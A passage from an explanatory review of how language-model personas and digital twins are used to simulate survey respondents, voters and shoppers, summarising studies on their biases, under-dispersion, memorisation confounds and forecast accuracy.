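Li and colleagues used six openly available models to generate about a million personas. They then used the personas to simulate votes in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 US presidential elections and answers to 500 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions and real people's answers to them.

In one simulation of the 2024 US presidential election, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and answered as them. Personas with only census attributes came closest to the real result, in which Donald Trump won 31 of the 50 states. The simulated vote moved further left as the model wrote more of each persona, and the Democrats won every state when the personas were free-form descriptions. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections shifted in the same way, even though the models had probably seen those results in training.

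To compare simulated and real answers, Li and colleagues used an alignment score,

1 − W(p̂, p),

where p̂ is the simulated distribution of answers and p the real one. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by how far it moves, to turn one distribution into the other. For a two-party vote this is just the difference in vote share. If a party gets 70% in the simulation and 50% in reality, the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. On OpinionQA, the persona level affected the score more for some of the 15 topics than for others.

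The left-leaning results could have come from the model that wrote the personas or from the one that answered as them. To find out, Li and colleagues had every model answer as the personas written by each of the others. If only the answering were biased, the persona level should have made little difference for a given answering model. They found the same kind of bias across the combinations, so the added text itself shifts the results. Another model, Yi-34B, leaned right in a simulation of the 2020 election.

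The check does not show that the invented details are false, because a model might lean left when it reads any vivid description, including a true one. Testing that would require equally detailed descriptions of real people. The personas' wording does suggest that the details are unrepresentative. The free descriptions were markedly more positive than the other levels, and often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community" but included little about hardship. All six models date from 2023 or 2024, so current ones may drift by a different amount.

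Li and Yao found a similar drift when they gave some of these personas to GPT-4.1. It picked the right 2024 winner in eight of nine states when the personas had only census attributes, but in only five when they also had the objective attributes Llama had chosen. Developers could avoid this particular problem by drawing income and education from anonymous census records, which list both for the same person.

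A simulation can also predict the right winner but get the vote shares badly wrong. Choosing the most likely answer for each persona turns a majority into near unanimity. When personas were described only by census attributes, GPT-4.1 gave Kamala Harris 98.2% of the vote in California, where she won 58.7%. It had every Black persona vote for her, compared with 83% of real Black voters.

An inferred trait can make a simulation more accurate. In *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to simulate the 2020 election in 21 states. With demographics alone, the weighted average error in the vote shares was 22.8 percentage points. Adding information about the candidates and their programmes lowered it to 15.0. When the model also had to place each persona on a scale from liberal to conservative before voting,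 the error fell to 5.2. GPT-4o may have memorised the result, but the same model also produced the 22.8-point error. Yu and colleagues added a single trait closely tied to the vote, whereas a free description adds many unchecked details.

### Collections of personas for training data

Developers also use personas to vary the examples they train language models on, where variety can matter more than matching the proportions of a real population. Ge, Chan and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent built Persona Hub, which they described in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (2024). They showed web pages to a language model and asked it who would be likely to read, write or like each text. For a page on injections for children, for example, the model suggested a paediatric nurse. Over six rounds, the model then invented people connected to each persona,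 such as the nurse's patient. After the team removed near-duplicates, just over a billion personas remained.

GPT-4 used these personas to write about a million maths problems, and GPT-4o solved them. A small model trained on the problems and solutions scored 64.9% on MATH, a standard test of competition problems, compared with 49.6% for the standard instruction-trained version of the same model. The comparison included no model trained on problems written without personas, so it shows that the problems were useful but not how much the personas contributed.

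Ge and colleagues measured diversity by comparing embeddings, which represent each text's meaning. Even when two personas had a similarity of 0.9, most pairs of maths problems written from them had a similarity of only 0.6 to 0.75. They concluded that Persona Hub can keep data diverse across a billion examples. But they tested only a few hundred pairs, and a billion personas form about 500 million billion pairs, so many near-duplicates could still occur.

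In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) measured the variety of wording instead. One measure was how much a program can compress a set of texts, since repetitive text shrinks more. Two sets of persona-based requests shrank by factors of 2.84 and 3.20, and two human-written sets by factors of 2.47 and 2.58.

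Kambhatla and colleagues also asked models to answer 100 creative-writing requests as 100 different personas. When answers were limited to the length of human ones, DeepSeek-V3's text compressed by a factor of 2.29 without a persona, 2.24 with a short one such as "a PR manager", and 2.20 with a detailed one. The lower factors mean that personas made the wording slightly more varied, but the extra detail made almost no further difference.

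NVIDIA uses its personas to train its Nemotron models. The personas supply characters for simulated users, settings for logic puzzles, and people who make requests that the model should refuse. NVIDIA argues that without personas, 10,000 generated customer queries would be variations on a few types of customer. As evidence of diversity, NVIDIA cites more than 560 occupations and the many clusters that form when a program groups the persona descriptions by meaning. Neither measure shows whether a model behaves differently when it plays different personas.

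Advertised sizes can also mislead. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* points out that NVIDIA counts the Korean set as seven million personas because each of its million records has seven descriptions. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion records, about one for every person alive. In a controlled study of 400 trials, its simulated people correctly showed or suppressed an assigned behaviour 91.5% of the time. This measures whether a model follows its instructions, not whether a real person of that description would behave that way.

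Matching personas to a census may also have little effect on the opinions they express. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 20,000 personas from Persona Hub, which does not aim to mirror any population, with 20,000 from NVIDIA's US set. The two groups' answers to a political test had broadly similar distributions, which suggests that the model playing the personas had a strong influence.

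### Correcting the population

Developers can calibrate the finished personas to known totals by reweighting them. If too many lean Democratic, for example, the developer can give those personas less weight. This corrects the balance of party support, but it does not make the personas less cheerful, and it fails if the model has written no Republicans at all. Li and colleagues regard calibrating to realistic combinations of attributes, and not just to separate totals, as an open research problem.

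Developers can also start from real people. *Synthia* (2025) builds personas from the posts of users of Bluesky, a social network. This gives the details some basis in an actual life, but it leaves out people who seldom post or who post in languages other than English. Some of the records in *MatrAIx* come from biographies, reviews, surveys and people who agreed to describe themselves. Long interviews can supply enough detail for digital twins, and chat logs can show how customers write to an assistant.

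Real conversations can also help developers decide which attributes to include. *DeepPersona* collected hundreds of attributes from thousands of real conversations with ChatGPT, and its personas covered 32% more attributes than earlier ones. According to the fuller paper, *DeepPersona* (2025), its simulated citizens of various countries deviated 17% less from real data on a standard personality test than citizens a language model simulated without this method.

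A third approach selects personas to include rare types. *PersonaFactory* (2026) limits how many personas may share a category and removes near-duplicates, which left 743,010 personas from 177 countries. A shop could use such a collection to find out whether its AI assistant fails with 90-year-olds, who would rarely appear in a random sample. The average score would overweight rare customers, so the shop would have to reweight the scores by each group's real share of its customers.

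Selection cannot supply knowledge about rare types of people. Ge and colleagues added people connected to existing personas to Persona Hub, partly to include those who seldom appear on the web. One example is a beggar derived from a shelter worker. The model generates the beggar from what it already associates with shelters, so the collection gains a new type of person but no new information about how such a person would behave.

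## Simulated people answering survey questions

Once the shop has a set of personas, it can use silicon sampling to estimate what customers would think of an assistant before any of them have seen it.

The shop first decides whose opinions it wants, for example those of American adults who buy household goods online. It writes a persona for each simulated respondent, based either on a real person's answers to an earlier survey or on attributes drawn at random in realistic proportions. It then adds a question with its answer options and sends the whole text to a language model. The prompt might look like this:

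> You are a 67-year-old woman living in Ohio. You finished high school, your household earns about $40,000 a year, and you are politically moderate. Answer the question below as this person would. Reply with a number only.
>
> How comfortable would you be asking an automated assistant, instead of an employee, for a refund? (1) Very comfortable (2) Somewhat comfortable (3) Not very comfortable (4) Not at all comfortable

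The shop repeats this for every persona and counts the replies. It starts a new conversation each time so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. If the personas include too few members of some group, the shop gives that group's answers more weight.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, say 55% to "very comfortable" and 30%, 10% and 5% to the other options. The shop can record these probabilities, use them to draw one reply at random, or take the most likely one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely replies. At zero, every persona with this description would answer "very comfortable".

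If simulated people always give the most likely answer, the survey's overall result can be correct even when the result for every group is wrong. Suppose half of customers are younger and half are older, and 60% of the younger customers and 40% of the older ones like the idea of an assistant. If every persona gives its group's more common answer, the simulated figures are 100% for younger customers and 0% for older ones, but the total is still 50%, the same as among the real customers.

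Comparisons with real surveys have found this pattern in a milder form. Verasight, a company that surveys real people, gave a model the demographic and political details of 1,500 participants in one of its polls and compared the model's answers with theirs. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, its first investigation found that synthetic answers to frequently asked political questions came within four percentage points of the real totals. The error averaged 10 points within subgroups and could reach 30 points for the smallest ones.

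### Why GPT-3 seemed faithful

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They wrote short first-person descriptions based on the records of real participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. They then had GPT-3, a 2020 model that only continued the text it was given, complete a sentence about how each participant had voted.

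The simulated and real votes agreed closely in all three elections studied, from 2012 to 2020. *AI-generated survey data*, an online summary of this research, reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. These are tetrachoric correlations, which assume that a continuous leaning underlies each two-way choice and estimate how closely the leanings agree. GPT-3 also reproduced the links between people's attributes and their votes. The simulated links differed from the real ones by an average of 0.026 on Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. OpenAI released GPT-3 before the 2020 election, so memorization cannot explain the whole result.

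Argyle and colleagues concluded that the model had learned many viewpoints, each tied to particular backgrounds, and that a description of a person could elicit the right one. They named this property algorithmic fidelity and said researchers must check for it separately in each domain. The presidential vote was a favourable test because the descriptions included party and ideology, which predict American votes very well. The model did worst with political independents, for whom party is a weak predictor.

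In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how far the result extended by drawing personas from a group's overall demographics instead of copying individual people. According to *AI-generated survey data*, the simulated vote shares still matched the real 2020 shares almost exactly, and about 200 personas were enough for a stable figure. But 99.96% of the simulated Democrats and 99.22% of the simulated Republicans voted for their party's candidate, a far more extreme split than among the real respondents. The method reproduced the answers to only one of ten multiple-choice questions on other subjects. The model tended to give inoffensive answers on race, gender, religion and sexuality, whatever the persona.

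### Close averages and wrong relationships

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to Pew survey questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. When the models were not given a persona, their opinions differed from the groups' about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' opinions differ on climate change. Every group's opinions were closer to those of the overall population than any model's were. Describing a group in the prompt did not remove the mismatch.

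Part of the problem came from training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Models without this training leaned towards the views of people with lower incomes, while models with it leaned towards those of liberal, educated and well-paid people, who resemble the crowd workers giving the ratings. The models trained on feedback also varied much less in their answers. One of OpenAI's models gave more than 99% probability to a single option on most questions, so sampling its replies at random would have restored almost no variety.

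Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, examined what happens when researchers use simulated answers as they would use real survey answers. They gave ChatGPT personas based on real ANES participants and had it rate social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer", a scale on which higher numbers mean warmer feelings. The average simulated ratings were within one standard deviation of the real ones. This standard is lenient, because if real ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a simulated average could be 20 points off and still meet it.

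Social scientists usually want to know more than the average answer. They use regression to estimate, for example, how much more warmly churchgoers rate a group than otherwise similar people do. Bisbee and colleagues found that 48% of the regression coefficients calculated from simulated answers differed significantly from those based on real answers. Of these, 32% had the opposite sign, so a researcher relying on ChatGPT would have got the direction of a relationship wrong in about 15% of all cases.

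The simulated ratings also varied too little, which matters when researchers use them to plan a study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ points between two groups, a researcher needs roughly

16 × σ² / Δ²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. For a 5-point difference and a standard deviation of 25, that is 400 people per group. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 8, the formula gives 41, and the real study would be far too small. Bisbee and colleagues found errors of about this size, with the required samples too low by roughly a factor of ten. The same prompt also gave substantially different results in April and July 2023, because OpenAI had changed the model without announcing it.

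### Twins of real people

These experiments described each person by a few attributes, which leave most differences between people unexplained. Digital twins use much more information about each person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave GPT-4o the full transcript each time it answered as that person. The people and their twins then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked American attitudes since 1972.

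People do not always answer a survey the same way twice, so Park and colleagues had participants retake it two weeks later. They divided the accuracy of each participant's simulated twin by the participant's consistency with their own earlier answers. This ratio averaged 0.85, compared with 0.71 for personas built from demographics alone.

The interviews gave no such advantage in economic games, in which people decide how to share or invest money. This may be because people who talk about their lives for two hours will mention their faith, marriage or politics, which the GSS covers, but will rarely reveal how they would split $5 with a stranger.

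Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for building twins. In January 2025 they recruited 2,509 Americans through Prolific, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Over four rounds, participants answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and handling of money, and about whether they would buy 40 products at given prices. The last round repeated some of the earlier tasks to measure consistency. The 2,058 people who finished each spent almost two and a half hours and earned $37.

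### The mega-study

The largest test of digital twins used these same people. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring by algorithm, luxury goods, political news and creativity. They registered 164 outcomes to compare before collecting any data. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with about 128,000 characters of one person's earlier answers, and it answered the same questions as that person. Many of the questions were new, so their results could not have been in the model's training data.

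| What the study compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of individual answers | 0.748 on average, against 0.629 for random answers |
| Correlation between people's answers and their twins' | 0.197 on average, and positive for 157 of 164 outcomes |
| Distance between the average answers | 0.352 standard deviations, with a significant difference for 125 outcomes |
| Spread of the answers | Narrower among twins for 154 outcomes, significantly so for 146 |

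Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's length. On a scale from 1 to 5, an answer that is one point off scores 0.75. When participants repeated tasks in the earlier study, they scored 0.817 against their own previous answers. The twins' score of 0.748 is 92% of that, so a company could advertise them as "92% as accurate as people themselves". By the same calculation, random answers would be 77% as accurate.

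An error of 0.352 standard deviations in an average is large. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking about ten real people would give an estimate about as accurate.

The researchers then varied how much information they gave the model about each person. Twins based on the full record were not significantly more accurate than personas based on only 14 demographic facts, and their average answers were no closer to the real averages. The extra detail did make the twins' answers more varied, though still not varied enough, and it raised the correlation. A summary a tenth as long worked about as well as the full record.

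### Why accuracy and correlation diverge

Suppose four customers rate the shop's assistant from 1 to 5. One simulator predicts the same sensible rating for everyone. Another ranks the customers in the correct order, but every rating it predicts is one point too low.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rating | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Same guess for all | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.875 | 0 |
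| One point too low | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 1 |

A simulator can raise its accuracy by staying near the middle of the real answers, even if it cannot tell people apart. If real answers are spread evenly over a scale, choosing the midpoint for everyone gives an accuracy of 0.75, about the same as the twins' score. Correlation is unaffected by a constant error and measures only whether people who give higher answers than others have twins who do so too. It is undefined when the guess is the same for everyone, and Peng and colleagues count it as zero.

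For one outcome in the mega-study, a rating of how much people felt they lacked control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics alone to 0.555 with full information, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. A shop needs correlation to pick out the customers most likely to complain, but estimating how many will complain requires accurate averages, which the added detail did not provide.

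Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question. A high correlation is easier to achieve across questions. For example, nearly everyone likes free returns and dislikes long waits, so a simulator that reproduces only this pattern will correlate well with almost any customer across those two questions, even though it can't predict which customers mind waiting most.

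A correlation of 0.2 is low, corresponding to about 4% of the variance in people's answers, but other methods do not do much better. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard prediction program, on the same personal information plus some people's real answers to the question being predicted. XGBoost needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins, which used none. With answers from 650 people, its correlation was still below 0.29, and with demographics alone it never exceeded 0.18. Much of what people say in a survey apparently cannot be predicted from 500 of their other answers.

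### Whose twins do worst, and on which questions

The twins' answers correlated more strongly with real people's on social matters, personality and dealings with technology than on politics and questions where one answer makes a better impression. The twins also tended to answer every factual question correctly, and they behaved more rationally than the people they represented.

The twins' opinions also differed from those of their human counterparts in consistent directions. The twins were more trusting of other people, more willing to pay taxes for health care and more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and they found targeted advertising less intrusive. This favorable view of technology is a problem for the shop, because simulated customers who say they are happy to discuss refunds with a machine may be reflecting the model's bias rather than the customers' views. The correlation on technology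 questions does not rule this out, because a correlation can be high even when every twin is too enthusiastic.

Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and religious habits. Peng and colleagues suspect that the underlying model was trained on more text from these groups, but they did not test this. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or models from other companies did not improve results overall.

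In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published a test of digital twins that compared AI-generated answers with the results of high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

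Both faults often arise when a model treats an attribute as a stronger guide to opinion than it is. Simulated people who share the attribute then answer too much alike, and those who differ in it answer too differently. Sun and colleagues' almost unanimous partisans are an extreme case. Adding more Republican or Black personas would not correct the errors for those groups, because the errors are in the responses and each added persona would repeat them.

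Pew also examined topical questions separately. These are particularly difficult because a model can have learned little about an issue that arose after its training. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports on four experiments at Verasight. A system of simulated respondents called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party people wanted in Congress. Pollsters ask both questions constantly, so a model has many published results to draw on. The error was as high as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Giving the system live news did not help, nor did using newer models or combining several.

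Verasight earns its money from human respondents, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated ones. But its results agree with those of Pew and the academic studies. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) compared models on issues of varying prominence and on rare types of respondent. They likewise found the models better than random guessing but not accurate enough for marketers or public officials to use.

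### Opinions that fit together too well

Even if a simulation got the percentages right for every question, it could still give individual simulated people unrealistic combinations of answers. Real people often hold opinions that do not usually go together, such as supporting both gun ownership and higher taxes. Political scientists use the term "constraint" for the degree to which one opinion predicts another.

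In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) had 28 language models answer 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey as personas with demographic traits. They calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, for the models and for real respondents.

One of their measures was the share of all variation that lies along a single dimension, such as a line from left to right, known as the first principal component. If every pair among k questions has the same positive correlation r, that share is

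(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

For 52 questions it is about 12% when r is 0.1 and about 41% when r is 0.4. A second measure was the determinant of the correlation matrix, which is 1 when no answer helps to predict another and falls to 0 when at least one answer can be worked out exactly from the rest.

The models' personas had substantially higher constraint than real people. Their answers depended too much on the main dimension and lacked the weaker patterns that cut across it in the real data. When Barrie and Cerina removed the part of the correlations that demographic traits could explain, constraint fell far more for the models than for people, so the models were deriving opinions from demographics more than people do.

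A political party looking for voters with mixed views, or a shop looking for customers who like new technology but want a human employee to handle their money, would therefore find too few of them in a simulated population. Reweighting the personas cannot add a mixed type that none of them represents.

### When simulated shoppers matched real ones

The most favourable result from market research comes from *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025). Maier, Aslak and colleagues used data from 57 surveys by Colgate-Palmolive, with 9,300 human responses in total. Respondents had read about a new personal care product, such as a toothpaste, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy it.

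When the team asked a language model directly for a rating, the distribution of answers was unrealistic, so they had the simulated shopper reply in a sentence or two, such as "I might try it if it's not too expensive". A program then used embeddings to compare the reply's meaning with that of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The more the reply resembled a statement, the more probability the program gave to that statement's rating. A hesitant reply might count as 20% a two, 50% a three and 30% a four.

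The resulting distributions were close to the real ones, scoring above 0.85 on a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical distributions and falls as the largest gap between their cumulative shares grows. Across products, the simulated average ratings tracked the real ones 90% as well as ratings from a second group of real people would have.

At least some under-dispersion thus comes from forcing a model to choose a number, and a better way of extracting the answer can reduce it. The study also fits a common business task well. A company with dozens of ideas for a new toothpaste needs to rank them roughly correctly so it can discard the weak ones cheaply.

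The 90% refers to averages for whole products, not to agreement between individual simulated shoppers and their human counterparts, so it does not conflict with the mega-study's low individual correlations. The comparison also measured only what people said they would buy, and sales may differ. Shoppers have written about toothpaste online for decades, so a language model has much more to draw on than it would for a new kind of service or for customers who rarely write reviews.

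### Measurement or forecast

Researchers disagree about what a silicon sample is supposed to be. Recht distinguishes measurements, which must be tied to something that exists and can be quantified, from forecasts, which predict a quantity that has not yet occurred. An election forecast doesn't require talking to anyone, and some experts base theirs on economic growth and the president's approval rating. By this standard, a silicon sample is a legitimate forecast and should be judged by how often it is right. Recht thinks language models are excellent at prediction and that the real disputes are about measurement.

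The Pew Research Center does not use simulated respondents to measure opinion. "Polling is fundamentally about humans", its vice president of methods, Courtney Kennedy, said in an interview described in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). Prolific, whose business also depends on human participants, came to a similar view after comparing 996 Americans with simulated versions of them, some of which were prompted with whole interview transcripts. Its researchers recommend simulation for early exploration but not as a replacement for measurement, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*.

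One reply is that ordinary polls are already partly forecasts. Few of the people pollsters contact take part, so pollsters adjust the answers with statistical models of who is missing and who will vote. Recht suggests that some pollsters could probably drop the interviews and rely on the model alone. He also questions judging simulated samples against real ones, since a difference between them does not by itself prove that the real sample was right.

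The adjusted poll still differs from the simulation in an important way, because it collects new answers from people. If a news story changed people's minds yesterday, some of today's respondents will answer differently, even if the pollster hasn't heard of the story. A silicon sample can reflect the change only if the developer supplies the news and the model correctly predicts how people react to it.

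Users can also know less about the error in a simulated survey than in a real one. For a random sample of 1,000 people, sampling theory gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, even on a subject nobody has studied before. Refusals to take part make the true margin larger, but the calculation provides a starting point. The same formula also gives three points for 1,000 personas, but that result means very little. When Morris and colleagues increased their simulated sample from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A simulated survey is a forecast, and its margin can be found only by comparing earlier forecasts with the actual results on similar questions. For a new question, it may be hard to say which earlier ones are similar.

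Some sellers of simulated people reject surveys as the standard. Aaru argues, using the example of heirs and their parents' wealth managers, that people misjudge or misstate their own behaviour and that a simulation can come closer to what they will do. If so, disagreement with a survey could even count in the simulation's favour. Records of behaviour can settle case by case whether the simulation forecasts better. The mega-study gives some reason to doubt that it does, because its twins gave socially desirable answers more readily than people did and reported less use of Netflix and TikTok than their human counterparts did.

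## Predicting answers to new questions, future events and experiments

A simulated survey used as a forecast should be judged by how well it predicts results that nobody knows yet. Most published comparisons are easier tests because they use surveys and elections whose results were public before the model finished training.

### Why old surveys are a poor test

A language model learns from web pages, books and news, which contain poll results, election returns and many articles about both. When researchers ask it to simulate a published survey, it may simply repeat a result from its training data. Its average error on such a test is

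m × r + (1 − m) × e,

where m is the share of questions whose results the model has memorised, r is its average error on those questions, and e is its average error on the others. The shop cares only about e, since nobody has published its customers' views of its assistant.

Suppose one model has memorised 60% of the results in a test, with an error of 1 point on those and 12 points on the rest. Its test error is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 12 = 5.4 points. Another model that has memorised nothing and is off by 5.4 points on every question gets the same score. On a new question the two would be off by 12 and 5.4 points, but researchers can't tell them apart without knowing how much each has memorised. They rarely know this, because companies seldom publish their training data. A newer model's training data may also include more surveys, so its score on an old test can improve while its error on new questions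 stays the same.

A test is still valid when a model uses general knowledge from its training data. For example, a model that has learned how strongly party membership predicts votes can apply that knowledge to an election that has not happened yet.

A clean test therefore needs outcomes that did not exist when the developers trained the model. Researchers also have to fix their forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes and compare them with other forecasts from the same date, because some outcomes, such as landslide elections, are easy to predict. Existing results that have stayed private are nearly as good as future outcomes, as with the answers to the new questions in the mega-study of digital twins.

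### The 2026 Senate elections

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) tested simulated voters on 14 competitive Senate races in the US midterm elections of November 2026. The team drew 1,000 personas per state from a table of 21 million combinations of attributes, which had been adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party membership. OpenAI's GPT-6 then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. The team froze the forecasts five weeks before election day and later compared them with preliminary results.

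| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

A forecast of 50% to 50% in a race that ends 54% to 46% has an error of 8 points in the margin. The table's first row gives root-mean-square errors, each the square root of the average squared error across races. The square of this error equals the square of the average lean plus the variance of the errors around that average. Without their lean towards Republicans, the simulated forecasts would still have been off by about √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0 points, and the polling averages by about 5.1. Correcting the lean would have removed much of the error, but nobody knew the size of the lean before the election.

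The simulated voters generally reproduced which groups leaned further towards each party. Their subgroup estimates correlated at 0.79 with the CNN Voter Poll's, but they understated the differences between groups. The errors were largest for young voters, independents who leaned towards neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. A persona's party and past vote are weak predictors of how these people will vote, and these groups are also the most likely to make one election differ from the last.

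Verasight's commercial interest in human surveys matters less here, because the election results are public and the firm used a recent model and an elaborate method. A more serious limitation is that the 14 races took place on one day under the same national conditions, so they provide less evidence than 14 elections held at different times would. The difference in the number of winners called correctly is also only one race.

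Human polls also vary widely in quality. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared the final polls of five organisations in six close Senate races. The average error in the margin ranged from 2.10 points for The New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, and every error of more than 5 points understated the Democrats. These figures cover fewer races and later polls than Verasight's comparison, but they suggest that a simulation can be less accurate than a polling average and still be about as accurate as a weak pollster.

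Another simulation of the 2026 midterms, *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), erred in the opposite direction. It gave simulated voters life stories, memories of important events and, in some cases, current news, then had them decide in several steps whether to vote and for whom. The simulation put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead in the House elections, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas with only demographic attributes had leaned less towards the Democrats, so the added detail moved the estimate in the right direction but much too far. This comparison is with other polls, not the election result. Still, one fixed adjustment for political bias could not correct both simulations, because the direction of the error depends on how developers build the simulated voters.

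### Questions that pollsters seldom ask

Elections suit simulation because so much has been written about them. In June 2026, Morris and colleagues tested THESEUS, their system of digital twins, on 16 questions. It came within about 2 points on presidential approval and party preference for Congress but did much worse on less familiar subjects, with an average error of 6.6 points.

The way the researchers built the twins helps to explain the difference. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from anonymous census records, which do not contain political views. Using about 15,000 real interviews, they estimated how party, ideology and past vote depend on demographics, and assigned these traits to the simulated people. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to give each answer. Party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variance in answers to the two easy questions. For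 those questions, the model mainly had to infer an obvious answer from a person's party, and a simple regression might have done as well.

The largest error, 12.8 points, was on how much people had heard about a January 2026 US strike in Venezuela, which happened after the model was trained. The system was also off by 11.0 points on a choice between tax cuts and social spending, and by 10.1 on whether people would consider voting for a new party. Both subjects were older than the model, so missing news can't be the only reason for the errors. Party labels are less useful for predicting answers to these questions, and many people have never thought about them. In an earlier Verasight study of 52 mostly non-political questions, the average error was 14.5 points.

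Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 from the real interviews to find out how much error chance alone would produce. If half the public gives some answer, a random sample of that size is off by about 1.3 percentage points on average. The errors on the two easy questions were not much larger than this, while the error on Venezuela was about ten times as large. An error that large is nearly all bias, which is why adding simulated people hardly helped.

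The estimates were less accurate within parties than overall. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, because the system's estimates for Democrats and Republicans were too close to an even split. Earlier simulations had shown partisans as almost unanimous. The way the model was asked may have contributed to this reversal, since a model that gives probabilities instead of choosing one answer can divide its prediction between answers for every person.

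Asking the model to reason step by step about each person lowered the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Giving the model a summary of current news made most answers worse, because it applied the summary's national figures to every simulated person, erasing the differences between them.

Language models can sometimes predict answers to new questions. According to TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (2026), researchers had GPT-4 invent personality traits from sources that included a Bosch oven manual. GPT-4 then predicted the overall pattern of answers months before about 600 people gave theirs, so it could not have memorised them. This task may suit language models because people tend to give similar answers to questions with similar meanings, and a model can estimate similarity of meaning from text alone.

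### Predicting a person's other answers

A simulation can match a population's totals without predicting any individual's answers. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested individual prediction using a telephone survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan, conducted after the January 2024 elections. They gave language models each person's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, then asked the models to predict that person's answers to 14 others. The survey data are public, but a model is less likely to have memorised one anonymous person's answers than a national percentage.

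| Method | Exact answers predicted |
|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 46.6% |
| Regression on demographic details | 47.0% |
| Best language model (Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters) | 52.1% |
| Random forest, a standard prediction program | 58.3% |

The random forest was trained on about 960 people's answers to the questions it had to predict. The language models had no such examples, though Ku and colleagues did tell them how the population as a whole had answered. They point out that the best language model reached roughly 90% of the random forest's accuracy. Always giving the most common answer reaches 80% of that accuracy, so the language model achieved about half of the random forest's improvement over that guess.

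Accuracy depended heavily on the subject. The three language models averaged 67% on which party would best improve welfare, about the same as the random forest's 66%. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, they averaged 23%, against 56% for the random forest. That question's 11-point scale makes exact predictions harder, but it applied to both methods. Ku and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models hedge on such a sensitive subject. However, removing the models' tendency to refuse requests raised accuracy on this question for one model and lowered it for another.

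The random forest's answers also varied less than the real ones, so under-dispersion is not limited to language models. The standard deviation of the forest's answers averaged 72% of the real figure, compared with 67% to 85% for the language models.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The shop may care more about what would change customers' minds than about what they think. For example, it might want to know whether a message about speed or one about privacy makes people more willing to use the assistant. A randomised experiment assigns each person a message by chance, and the treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average responses. A simulated experiment shows each message to a set of personas and compares the model's answers.

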